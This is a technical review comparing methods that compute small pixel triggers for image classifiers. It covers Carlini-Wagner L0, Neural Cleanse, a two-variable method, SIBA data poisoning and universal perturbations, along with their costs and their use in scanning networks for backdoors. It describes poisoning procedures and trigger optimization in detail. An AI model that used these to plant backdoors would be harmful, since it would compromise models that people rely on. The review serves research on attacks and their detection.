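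Li and colleagues added the triggers to random training pictures, changed the labels to the target class, and retrained already accurate ResNet-18 networks on the mixture. With L0 triggers of sizes 1 to 5, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 passed 90% within a few epochs and reached 100% with larger triggers, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.58 points from 73.44%. Training with triggers of small L2 size took more than ten epochs to converge.

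Li and colleagues confirmed that a network can learn a trigger of a few pixels, but Gu and colleagues had already shown this with a single bright pixel that they did not compute. A high ASR after retraining therefore cannot show that the mask's pixels are better than randomly chosen ones.

### Why a pixel may need to come back

Both adding and removing are greedy, and a small example shows how each can fail. Suppose that only three pixels matter, and that changing them raises the target's score by these amounts:

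| Pixels changed | Rise in the target's score |
|---|---|
| A | 8 |
| B, or C | 5 |
| A and B, or A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

Pixel A's effect overlaps with those of B and C, as might happen if all three form part of the same shape. If the label changes at a rise of 8, the smallest trigger is A alone. But a removal method starts with all three pixels, where A adds nothing because B and C already reach 10. It removes A, then stops with two pixels because neither B nor C is enough alone. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this possibility by calling their attack's result minimal "but possibly not minimum".

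If the label changes only at a rise of 10, a method that adds one pixel at a time fails instead, using three pixels where two would be enough. It starts with A, the best single pixel, and then needs both B and C to reach 10.

Removing several pixels at once is also risky because two pixels may have the same effect. Each looks unnecessary while the other remains, but if a threshold removes both, the effect is lost.

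A method that can reverse its choices can undo a bad one. Suppose it must keep only one pixel and has already dropped A and B, leaving C. Adding A back raises the score by 4, and dropping C then lowers it by only 1. The method can therefore replace C with A, the best single pixel.

Tao and colleagues say their adapted Carlini-Wagner attack produced larger and less successful triggers because it couldn't restore pixels it had removed. That is plausible, but the attack's scoring rule may also have contributed, and their comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Testing a version of the same attack that can restore pixels would separate them.

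### A mask that can fade in and out

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for finding backdoors, replaces the yes-or-no choice of pixels with a continuous mask. As Tao and colleagues restate it, the method optimizes the mask $m$ and the pattern $p$ together:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Since no entry of the mask is negative, $\|m\|_1$ is simply their sum. Unlike a count of pixels, it varies smoothly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a small mask matters compared with reaching the target class. For a grey picture, with $g_i(x)$ now the gradient of $L$ at pixel $i$ of the triggered picture, each step follows these two derivatives:

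$$\text{mask:}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g_i(x)\,(p_i - x_i) + \lambda \qquad\quad \text{pattern:}\;\; \frac{m_i}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g_i(x)$$

The average in the first derivative has the same form as the score $s_i$ that the removal method computes once per round. Neural Cleanse gets this average at every step from the backward pass it already runs. If a pixel lowers the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of mask, its mask value falls. The value can rise again later, because the derivative does not vanish when $m_i$ is 0.

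But a mask with a small sum can still change many pixels, because ten pixels with a mask value of 0.1 add as much to the penalty as one pixel with a value of 1. When Tao and colleagues ran the method ten times to make a clean CIFAR-10 network classify planes as dogs, a large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly. The faint pixels still mattered, since the ASR began to fall quickly once they had cut the trigger to 150 pixels.

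Because the mask multiplies the pattern, the search can also lose a pixel that would have helped if the trigger had made it white. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in every picture and the mean gradient there is $-2$, so brightening it would lower the loss. The trigger currently has $p_i=0.2$ and $m_i=0.05$. The derivative for the mask is $-2 \times (0.2-0.5) + \lambda = 0.6 + \lambda$, so the mask value falls. The derivative for the pattern is only $0.05 \times (-2) = -0.1$, so the colour improves slowly. With plain gradient steps, the mask reaches 0 long before the colour gets past 0.5, and then the colour stops changing.

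An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the steps for each variable, weakens this effect, but the colour still has zero gradient once the mask is 0. Tao and colleagues attribute the method's poor local optima to this product of two variables.

### Two variables for each pixel

Their own method has no mask. It uses two unbounded variables for each colour value, $b^+$ for making it brighter and $b^-$ for making it darker. With values between 0 and 1,

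$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b^+)+1\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b^-)+1\big)\Big)$$

Each tanh term runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the largest possible change. The method minimizes the targeted cross-entropy plus a weighted penalty that approximates the number of changed pixels:

$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} \max_{\text{colours}} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\big(\tfrac{b^+}{10}\big)+1\Big) + \sum_{\text{pixels}} \max_{\text{colours}} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tanh\big(\tfrac{b^-}{10}\big)+1\Big)$$

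Because the penalty uses the maximum over the three colours, changing all three by the same amount adds no more to it than changing one. During the search, the method adjusts the penalty's weight according to the current success rate.

A single variable $b$, with a pixel change of $\tanh(b)$, would cover both brightening and darkening, but it would make it hard to leave pixels unchanged. The change is zero only at $b=0$, where tanh is steepest, so moving $b$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the pixel by about 0.1. Small updates from the loss therefore keep moving pixels away from zero change, while the curve is flat only near full brightening and full darkening.

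With two variables, a change of zero lies on a flat part of both curves. Moving $b^+$ from $-3$ to $-2.9$ changes the value by only about 0.0005, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to record. Pixels that the trigger doesn't need can therefore settle there. They can also become part of the trigger again, because the slope is small but not zero.

The group removed parts of the method in turn and ran each version ten times on the same task, making the model classify planes as dogs. The table gives the averages over those runs.

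| Version | Pixels changed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 80.1% |
| Two variables, no tanh in the penalty | 46.4 | 79.7% |
| One variable, brightening only | 84.5 | 72.6% |
| One variable for both directions | 1,024 | 91.0% |
| One variable for both directions, no tanh in the penalty | 1,023.1 | 88.4% |

The two versions with one variable for both directions changed almost every pixel, as expected from the argument about slopes. Their higher ASR is no advantage here, because the aim was a small trigger. The tanh in the penalty matters much less. Triggers were about eight pixels larger without it, which is less than the standard deviation of ten pixels between runs. These results all come from one pair of classes on one network.

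The finished triggers act much like replaced pixels, because adding 1 to a colour value and clipping gives full brightness whatever the original picture, and subtracting 1 gives zero. The method chooses the pixels and their colours with the same variables, so it avoids the product of mask and pattern that causes trouble in Neural Cleanse.

Tao and colleagues also describe a faster version, which keeps the tanh functions in the penalty but replaces those in the first formula with straight lines clipped at 0 and 1. When a pixel's $b^+$ and $b^-$ are both negative, the pixel does not change and the loss gradient no longer reaches these values. Only the penalty still acts on them, and it pushes them further down. This version worked equally well for natural triggers, but recovering injected ones required the full formula. They suspect that backdoored networks respond less linearly and need a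 smoother search.

### A fresh choice every few steps

An attacker can make a trigger both sparse and faint by limiting its L0 and L-infinity sizes together. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called SIBA. SIBA runs a form of shared PGD on a clean surrogate model and confines the changes to a mask of at most $k$ pixels, which it reselects at regular intervals.

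1. Draw a minibatch and compute the gradient $G$ of the summed targeted loss with respect to the trigger $\delta$.
2. At every $K$th step, set the mask $m$ to 1 for the $k$ entries with the largest $|G_i|$ and to 0 for all others.
3. Take a signed step, clip it to the limit, and erase everything outside the mask:

$$\delta \leftarrow m \odot \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(G)\big)$$

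The group used 200 steps with $\alpha=0.2$, $K=5$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, so the search selected the mask 40 times. A newly selected pixel can reach the limit in five steps, by which time the next selection is due. When a pixel leaves the mask, its perturbation resets to zero, but the gradient still covers it, so it can be selected again.

SIBA ranks pixels by gradient alone, whereas the removal methods multiply the gradient by the change. Every pixel has the same limit $\epsilon$, so to first order, moving a pixel from 0 to the limit lowers the loss by $\epsilon|G_i|$, and the pixels with the largest gradients give the largest reductions. The paper proves that the rule is optimal only for a trigger that starts from zero. It prints this condition as $\alpha=0$, which would make the step zero, but the proof uses a full step. Once the trigger has nonzero values, the gradient measures the benefit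 of changing a pixel further, which may differ from what the trigger would lose if that pixel's existing change were removed.

Gao and colleagues tested the choice of pixels separately from the choice of values by comparing their trigger with two others. One was random noise, and the other had optimized values at randomly chosen pixels. All three could change pixel values by at most 8/255 and could alter only about a tenth of the pixels, which is 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,600 for the 128 by 128 face photographs from VGGFace2. They poisoned 1% of the training data and changed the labels to the target class. The table gives the ASR in per cent after training.

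| Data and network | Random noise | Optimized values, random places | SIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.9 | 88.5 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1.5 | 66.4 | 91.2 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 96.2 |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 4.6 | 41.7 | 96.4 |

SIBA lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Choosing the pixels raised ASR by 9 and 25 points on the small images and by 68 and 55 points on the faces. These gains are much better evidence for pixel selection than a high ASR alone. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SIBA exceeded 90% ASR with 50 pixels, while optimized values at random positions needed 150 and random noise needed 200.

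A targeted UAP with the same limit on each value but spread over the whole picture reached only 69% to 86% in the same tests. This is surprising because a search that may use every pixel could also find the sparse trigger, so the best dense trigger is at least as good on the surrogate as the best sparse one. The sparse trigger's advantage must come from what happens in training or from how the group computed the UAP.

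The attacker does not need all the training data to find the trigger. With a tenth of the data, the surrogate classified only 70.7% of clean pictures correctly, but the ASR on the final network was still 97.1%. With a twentieth, the ASR fell to 65.4%.

With correctly labelled poison, the trigger could change up to 200 pixels, each by at most 16/255. SIBA's ASR rose from 62.4% with 1% of the data poisoned to 91.7% with 5%, which is half of the target class. At 5%, random noise reached 79.8% and optimized values at random places reached 73.5%. The lower ASR of the optimized values fits the concern that a trigger which already pushes pictures towards the target class can be harder to learn when the labels are correct, though SIBA did better than both.

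It is less clear how much SIBA gains from reversing its choices. Gao and colleagues varied $K$ from 5 to 20, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95%. But even with $K=20$, a 200-step search chooses the mask ten times. Comparing SIBA with a mask chosen once by gradient at the start would measure what the later choices add.

### Counting the gradients

The main cost of most of these methods is the number of backward passes. For an attack that optimizes the trigger repeatedly, it is roughly

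$$\text{inputs} \times \text{steps per run} \times \text{pruning rounds} \times \text{values of } c$$

The next table applies this to a 100-pixel trigger computed from 100 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The figures are illustrations, not measurements, based on the assumption that each run has 1,000 steps (200 for SIBA), every step uses every picture, and only one value of $c$ or $\lambda$ is tried.

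| Method | Runs or steps | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 50 pairs, two gradients each | 10,000 |
| SIBA | 200 steps | 20,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, or two variables per pixel | one run | 100,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 925 runs on a single pattern | 925,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, removing 10% of the pixels per round | 24 runs | 2.4 million |
| Carlini-Wagner, removing one pixel per round | 925 runs | 92.5 million |

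The search over $c$ can multiply the last two figures. Doubling $c$ from $10^{-4}$ up to $10^{10}$ means trying as many as 47 values, and each failure requires a full run. The attacker can avoid most of these runs by starting each round from the last value of $c$ that worked, and can shorten the remaining runs by starting from the previous trigger.

Tao and colleagues explain the slowness of the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack differently. They write that it has to back-propagate to each pixel of each input and then sort the importance values of all pixels. If they mean that each pixel needs separate work, they are wrong, because one backward pass covers the whole picture. Scoring every pixel on 100 pictures takes 100 passes, which adds 0.1% to a run of 1,000 steps on the same pictures. If they mean only that gradients must reach every pixel of every input, that is also true of every step of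 Neural Cleanse and of their own method.

Sorting the scores cannot explain much either. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores. A computer can sort them with fewer than a million comparisons and find the smallest in one pass through the list.

The repeated optimization is a better explanation. The group ran every method for 1,000 epochs, but on ImageNet the adapted attack took roughly 40 to 260 times as long as the others, depending on the method and the pair of classes. If an epoch had been one pass through the generation set for every method, the adapted attack would have needed at most about twice as many backward passes as the others, so each of its epochs presumably contained many optimization steps.

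Removal is slow even for single pictures. In tests by Combey and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack took over an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples one by one, about ten minutes each. Their versions of JSMA took 100 seconds for all nine. Carlini and Wagner had reported at most a few minutes per picture.

Memory also limits the number of pictures, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass for every picture in the batch. Tao and colleagues could fit only 50 ImageNet pictures on their hardware when they ran the adapted attack, so they gave all the methods 50. A program can avoid this limit by adding up gradients from several smaller batches, which gives the same average with the same number of backward passes.

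## 2022: speed, trigger size and attack success compared

The number of backward passes suggests which methods should be slow. Tao and colleagues also timed four methods on the same networks: the adapted Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, a targeted UAP, Neural Cleanse, and their own method, which uses two variables for each colour value. All the networks were clean, so every trigger in this comparison is a natural one.

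### Data, thresholds and hardware

Each trigger had to make the network classify pictures of one victim class as one target class. The generation set contained 100 pictures for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs, and 50 for ImageNet. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 from Keras, a public software library. The group measured attack success rate (ASR) on unseen pictures of the victim class.

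The group ran every method for 1,000 epochs, a deliberately generous number because the methods converge at different speeds. Carlini-Wagner, Neural Cleanse and the two-variable method had to reach an ASR of 90% on the generation set. The UAP had no such threshold because it might never have reached 90%. Instead, the change to any one value was limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.03 for SVHN.

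Most experiments ran on a server with two 12-core Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and eight Quadro RTX 6000 graphics cards. Generating a single trigger seems to have used only a small part of this machine. For turtles classified as kangaroos, a desktop with one GTX 1070 Ti needed 21.1 minutes for the UAP (22.7 on the server), 10.6 for Neural Cleanse (9.0) and 5.4 for the two-variable method (4.3).

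### Eight pairs of ImageNet classes

The victim classes were loggerhead turtles and Persian cats, with four target classes for each. Each cell in the table shows the time in minutes, the number of changed pixels (out of 50,176) and the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Victim and target | Carlini-Wagner | Targeted UAP | Neural Cleanse | Two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, snowbird | 846 / 1,849 / 0 | 21.2 / 50,171 / 0 | 9.2 / 26,032 / 60 | 4.4 / 432 / 72 |
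| Turtle, robin | 1,040 / 1,674 / 0 | 21.8 / 50,172 / 0 | 9.2 / 26,094 / 34 | 4.1 / 467 / 60 |
| Turtle, grouse | 1,036 / 2,150 / 0 | 22.9 / 50,174 / 0 | 9.5 / 25,977 / 14 | 4.0 / 675 / 60 |
| Turtle, kangaroo | 1,080 / 2,165 / 0 | 22.7 / 50,173 / 2 | 9.0 / 26,583 / 28 | 4.3 / 822 / 70 |
| Cat, snowbird | 850 / 1,097 / 4 | 22.4 / 50,175 / 10 | 9.4 / 25,887 / 58 | 4.4 / 519 / 66 |
| Cat, robin | 983 / 1,063 / 2 | 22.9 / 50,176 / 14 | 9.4 / 26,358 / 46 | 4.5 / 433 / 54 |
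| Cat, grouse | 883 / 1,340 / 2 | 22.1 / 50,174 / 12 | 9.1 / 25,688 / 44 | 4.4 / 656 / 54 |
| Cat, kangaroo | 1,029 / 1,503 / 0 | 22.5 / 50,176 / 8 | 9.1 / 29,165 / 54 | 4.4 / 621 / 62 |
| Average | 968 / 1,605 / 1 | 22.3 / 50,174 / 5.75 | 9.2 / 26,473 / 42.25 | 4.3 / 578 / 62.25 |

The two-variable method was fastest, changed the fewest pixels and had the highest ASR in every row. Neural Cleanse had the second-highest ASR, but its triggers changed just over half the picture. The Carlini-Wagner triggers were much smaller but almost useless on unseen pictures. Even the two-variable method's ASR fell from at least 90% on the generation set to 62.25% on unseen pictures.

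Several of the paper's summary claims overstate these differences. The Carlini-Wagner triggers are 2.0 to 4.3 times as large as those of the two-variable method, and the UAP takes about five times as long, but the paper describes both differences as an order of magnitude. The Neural Cleanse triggers are 32 to 61 times as large, short of the claimed two orders of magnitude. The claims that the new method is 2.15 times faster than Neural Cleanse and has an ASR 20 points higher are correct.

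### How slow is Carlini-Wagner?

The paper also describes the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack as "often two to three orders of magnitude" slower than both Neural Cleanse and the two-variable method. The ImageNet results support roughly two orders of magnitude, not three, because the attack took 91 to 120 times as long as Neural Cleanse and 192 to 258 times as long as the two-variable method. The claim fails on small images, where the two-variable method was only 10.88 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 11.53 times faster on SVHN.

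Part of this difference may come from when the timing stopped. The small-picture ratios compare how quickly the methods converged. The ImageNet times look more like complete runs of 1,000 epochs, since Neural Cleanse took between 9.0 and 9.5 minutes for every pair, whatever the quality of the trigger. Picture size presumably matters too, because pruning and optimizing again takes longer when there are 49 times as many pixels to remove. On small pictures, the attack spent about 120 seconds finding a working trigger before it began to remove pixels.

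The UAP times are odder, because the UAP search should take about as long per epoch as the two-variable method. It needs one gradient per picture at each step and has no mask or penalty for changed pixels. Tao and colleagues also tested ten further ImageNet pairs, without Carlini-Wagner. On these, the UAP's average time fell from 22 minutes to 12, which they don't explain, while the times for Neural Cleanse and the two-variable method hardly changed. Batch size or another implementation detail could easily produce a factor of two, so the UAP's ratio of three to five is weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

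Carlini-Wagner took an average of 16 hours to generate one trigger, which is too slow for scanning a thousand classes in practice, even after any plausible correction to the measured time.

### What fifty test pictures can show

ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so each turtle is worth two percentage points. If a trigger works on a share $p$ of all turtles, the ASR measured on $n$ of them has a standard error of

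$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.6$ and $n=50$ this is 6.9 points. At the 95% level, a measured ASR of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%, and a measured 0% with a true rate of up to 7%.

In most single rows, the difference between the two best methods is too small to show which is better. For cats classified as robins, the difference between 46% and 54% is only four images. The average difference of 20 points also varies by victim class. It was 31.5 points for turtles and 8.5 for cats, and the difference for cats could be due to chance.

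The ranking of the methods is much more reliable than the size of any single difference. On the ten further pairs, whose victims included bullfrogs and chihuahuas, the average ASR was 55.8% for the two-variable method, 31.8% for Neural Cleanse and 6.6% for the UAP. The two-variable method beat Neural Cleanse on all 18 pairs, including these ten.

These calculations cover only the choice of test pictures, but the random start and the choice of generation pictures also add variation. When Neural Cleanse ran again on the desktop computer, its trigger for turtles classified as kangaroos changed 17,516 pixels instead of 26,583, and its attack success was 20% instead of 28%. Tao and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the other ImageNet pairs.

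### Small pictures and the trimming test

Chance affects the results less on CIFAR-10 because it has 1,000 test images per class. Tao and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs of its ten classes on a clean ResNet-20, and repeated the test for SVHN using another small convolutional network.

Here the Carlini-Wagner attack produced working triggers. For a few pairs, such as birds classified as planes, they were as small as those of the two-variable method. On average they were 17.25% larger and their ASR was 28.28% lower, which means an ASR of about 50% if the difference is in percentage points, or 56% if it is relative. In one of the worse cases, planes classified as birds, the trigger was 131% larger and its ASR was 50%, compared with 79% for the two-variable method. The near-total failure on ImageNet is therefore not a general property of the adapted attack.

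Neural Cleanse and the UAP change so many more pixels that a direct comparison of ASR would favour them. The group therefore removed the smallest changes from both kinds of trigger until each changed as many pixels as the corresponding trigger from the two-variable method. The table gives the average ASR in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, complete | CIFAR-10, trimmed | SVHN, complete | SVHN, trimmed |
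|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted UAP | 68.21 | 0.96 | 18.76 | 0.51 |
| Neural Cleanse | 65.52 | 39.83 | 76.55 | 75.87 |
| Two variables | 78.22 | not needed | 83.18 | not needed |

On CIFAR-10, removing the faint pixels from Neural Cleanse's triggers lowered attack success by 26 points. For planes classified as horses, the trimmed trigger succeeded only 7.3% of the time. On SVHN, trimming lowered attack success by less than one point. The group's explanation is that a few pixels can draw something like a digit, so most of the other changes were unnecessary.

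The SVHN result undermines a second test, which reversed the procedure. Tao and colleagues trimmed their own triggers until the ASR fell to Neural Cleanse's level, then compared sizes. Neural Cleanse's triggers were about ten times as large for nearly all pairs, but they had not been trimmed. The first test had shown that most of their pixels on SVHN could be removed with almost no loss of ASR, so the factor of ten mainly reflects pixels the triggers didn't need.

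Trimming also puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because once the weak pixels are removed, the colours of the rest are no longer the best ones for the smaller area. A fairer comparison would keep the trimmed mask fixed and optimize the colours again, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does after each removal. Neural Cleanse's 39.83% is therefore a lower bound on what it can achieve at that size.

The trimmed figures mean very little for the UAP, because it may change each value by at most 8/255. Forty of its pixels on a colour picture therefore have an L2 size of at most 0.34, while the same number of pixels at full strength can have an L2 size of 11. A comparison by L-infinity size would instead clip the two-variable trigger to 8/255, and a handful of pixels that faint would presumably fail too. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the UAP, which is not designed to change few pixels, is not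 directly comparable with their method.

### Rescaling and rotation

The transformation tests used pictures of turtles and the same four ImageNet targets. They left out Carlini-Wagner and the UAP, whose triggers already had a very low ASR. For these tests the group doubled the generation set to 100 pictures, because Neural Cleanse had done poorly on some targets with 50. The ASR of most Neural Cleanse triggers still fell to nearly zero when the group shrank the picture to 96% of its size or rotated it by two degrees. With kangaroos as the target, the two-variable trigger kept an ASR of around 40% under most transformations.

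The group then randomly rescaled the pictures by 1% and rotated them by one degree during the search, so that the triggers had to work despite small changes in size and angle. The next table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the four targets.

| Method | No change | 96% size | 80% size | Rotation by 2° | Rotation by 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 80.5 | 50.5 | 3 | 35 | 8 |
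| Neural Cleanse, trimmed | 62 | 27 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Two variables | 80.5 | 65.5 | 25 | 42 | 20 |

Across all the tested transformations and the unchanged pictures, the two-variable method averaged 47.5% and Neural Cleanse 35.55%. The paper reports 18.01% for the trimmed triggers, but three of the four averages behind that figure leave out the unchanged pictures. Including them, as all the other averages do, gives 21.8%. The two-variable method was more robust, but a five-degree tilt still disabled most of its triggers. Brown and colleagues trained their toaster sticker on a much wider range of positions and angles, an approach that would probably help here but require a larger trigger.

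The first column, for unchanged turtles, matters more for the main comparison, and there the two methods tied at 80.5%. In the earlier test, with 50 pictures and no transformations during the search, Neural Cleanse had averaged 34% on these four targets and the two-variable method 65.5%. The second test presumably kept the set of 100 pictures. The extra pictures, the random transformations or both removed the entire difference in ASR. Neural Cleanse's low ASR on ImageNet is therefore largely a result of the small generation set, which was limited only because more pictures would not fit into memory during the Carlini-Wagner attack.

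When the group trimmed the Neural Cleanse triggers to the size of the others, the attack success rate was 62% instead of 80.5%. One would also expect smaller triggers from a method designed to avoid faint, widespread changes.

### Why did the UAP do so badly?

An average attack success rate of 5.75% on ImageNet is far below what other groups have measured for targeted universal adversarial perturbations on ResNet-50. Most of those groups also had a harder task, because their perturbations had to work on images of every class.

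Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, built their perturbations from single FGSM steps. Their loop is the targeted version of the one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with one FGSM step in place of each DeepFool correction. It keeps a step only if the model then classifies the picture as the target class. They used the L2 form of FGSM, which follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length rather than its signs.

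They ran the search on 40,000 ImageNet pictures and tested the result on 10,000 others, also with the ResNet-50 from Keras. With an L2 limit of 3,000 on the scale from 0 to 255, the ASR was 46.6% for broccoli, 66.5% for golf balls and 74.4% for stone walls. The rates on the pictures used in the search were within 0.3 percentage points of these, so there was practically no overfitting. Tao and colleagues let each value change by up to 8, which gives a maximum L2 size of $8\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}104$. The limit of 3,000 therefore allowed about the same total change, although single values could change by more than 8.

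Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, used the Adam optimizer with batches of 20 pictures and an L-infinity limit of 10/255. They made five passes through 20,000 pictures, or 100,000 gradients. If an epoch is one pass, Tao and colleagues' UAP had 1,000 passes through 50 pictures, or 50,000 gradients. The computation was therefore similar, but Weng and colleagues reached an average ASR of 73% to 77% on ResNet-50 over eight target classes.

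In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with single victim classes, as Tao and colleagues did. They looked for perturbations that send one class to a chosen target and leave all other classes unaffected. They also varied the number of images per class while keeping the number of search steps at 500.

| Study | Victims | Pictures | Limit | ASR on ResNet-50 |
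|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | one class | 50 | 8/255 | 0–14% |
| Hirano and Takemoto | all classes | 40,000 | L2 of 3,000 | 47–74% |
| Weng and colleagues | all classes | 20,000 | 10/255 | 73–77% |
| Benz and colleagues | one class | 50 per class | 15/255 | 50% |
| Benz and colleagues | one class | 1,000 per class | 15/255 | 96% |

Results on other networks or with other methods are in the same range. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) uses a network to generate the perturbation and reports an average of 66.57% over ten classes with a limit of 10/255. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), a UAP computed from COCO photographs reached 53.4% on Inception v3.

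The shortage of pictures is the obvious explanation, and the figures from Benz and colleagues support it. Their attack success rate rose from 50% with 50 pictures per class to 64% with 100, 86% with 250 and 96% with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 46.7% to 83.2% over the same range.

But Weng and colleagues found that set size had almost no effect, down to 100 pictures, when they computed perturbations for the target "grey owl". The evidence is mixed even for untargeted attacks. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a method based on singular vectors that fooled networks on more than 60% of pictures after using only 64 pictures. The task set by Benz and colleagues may need more data because their perturbation must also leave some classes unaffected.

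The strength of the perturbation is a second possible explanation. In the tests by Benz and colleagues, the ASR on ImageNet climbed steeply as the limit rose from 2.5/255 to 10/255, then levelled off at around 90%. At 8/255 the curve is still steep, so a small increase in the limit can make the model classify many more images as the target class.

The cap on the loss is a third possible explanation. Tao and colleagues took their UAP, including the cap $\beta$, from Shafahi and colleagues and reversed it to aim at a target class. They do not give the value of $\beta$. If they kept the 9 that worked for the untargeted attack, nearly every turtle image may have started above the cap and contributed no gradient. This would fit the results of 0% for most turtle pairs, 8% to 14% for cats, an isolated 44% for tree frogs classified as goldfish, and 68.21% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.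 The UAP's 18.76% on SVHN fits less well, since SVHN also has ten classes, unless that network's predictions were unusually confident. Running the UAP again without the cap would be a quick test of this explanation.

Tao and colleagues also report a single setting for each of the other methods. Neural Cleanse can trade trigger size for ASR by changing the weight on its mask, and a Carlini-Wagner attack with a larger $\kappa$ keeps optimizing after the label has changed, which might help on unseen images. They give no value for $\kappa$ when describing the adapted attack. Researchers naturally know best how to tune their own method, and one setting per method cannot show how well the others would do with equally careful tuning. I would trust the ranking by number of pixels, which held on every dataset, and treat the ImageNet success rates of the three baselines as lower limits.

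### FGSM, PGD and JSMA did not take part

The comparison leaves out three of the four classic attacks: FGSM, PGD and JSMA. Tao and colleagues mention them as attacks on single inputs but report no results for them as trigger generators. The UAP is the closest substitute for FGSM and PGD, because it also takes gradient steps on one shared perturbation within an L-infinity limit. Its 5.75% result is not a reliable estimate of how PGD would perform, because similar searches did much better elsewhere.

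Those other searches are closer to direct tests. Hirano and Takemoto show that repeating FGSM steps over many images can build a strong targeted perturbation, though this is very different from taking a single shared step. Weng and colleagues' procedure is nearly a shared PGD, but it uses Adam instead of signed steps.

Weng and colleagues also tested one part of the Carlini-Wagner attack by running the same search with the logit margin and with cross-entropy. The margin reached 77.0% against 73.2% for cross-entropy on ResNet-50, and 77.9% against 78.8% on VGG-16. Since the margin loss works well for a shared perturbation, the adapted attack's near-zero ASR on ImageNet more likely comes from its pruning, its settings or its 50 pictures.

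Neither study compares running times. Hirano and Takemoto expected their loop to require less computation than training a network to generate perturbations, but left measuring this for later. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) reports separate times for computing a trigger and adding it to a picture. It compares its own method with four others, none of them FGSM, PGD or JSMA, and reports that its own computes a trigger much faster than the rest.

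*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports high success for targeted PGD in many settings. But it tested ResNet-18 models that already contained a backdoor, and the attack aimed at the backdoor's own target class, so we cannot infer from these results how well PGD would work on a clean network. No known later study compares FGSM, PGD and JSMA as trigger generators. There are no known measurements of JSMA triggers shared across images, even from separate studies, and the known success rates and times for JSMA are all for perturbations made for a single image.

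## 2022 to 2026: generated triggers in the search for hidden backdoors

Tao and colleagues compared triggers on clean models, but they developed their two-variable method for scanning, where nobody knows in advance whether the model is clean. A scanner searches for a trigger for each possible target class, then checks whether any of the results looks suspicious.

### One class with an unusually small trigger

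If a model has a planted backdoor, a small change is enough to make it classify images of other classes as the target class $t$. A trigger generated for any other class has to imitate real features of that class, which usually means changing more pixels. If one class has a much smaller trigger than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that optimizes a mask and a pattern together, turned this argument into a test. Let $s_i$ be the size of the trigger found for class $i$. The anomaly index measures how far $s_i$ lies from the median size:

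$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner reports a backdoor if a class has a trigger smaller than the median and an index above 2. Medians suit this test because one extreme value hardly affects them.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the scanner finds triggers of 9, 44, 47, 49, 50, 52, 53, 55, 58 and 61 pixels. The median is 51, and the median distance from it is 4. The first class has an index of $42/5.93 \approx 7.1$, so the scanner flags it. No other class exceeds 1.7.

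A threshold of 2 becomes less reliable as the number of classes grows, because a clean model with more classes has more chances to produce an outlier. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the trigger sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, at least one would cross the threshold 21% of the time with ten classes and 63% of the time with 43. Real trigger sizes may not follow this distribution, so these percentages are not expected false-alarm rates.

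### Smaller triggers, similar scanning accuracy

Some backdoors work only on images of one victim class, so a thorough scanner has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks Through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen et al.) reduces the computation by adapting a method for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Its scanner, K-Arm, repeatedly picks the labels that look most promising and runs optimization steps on them, instead of completing every search.

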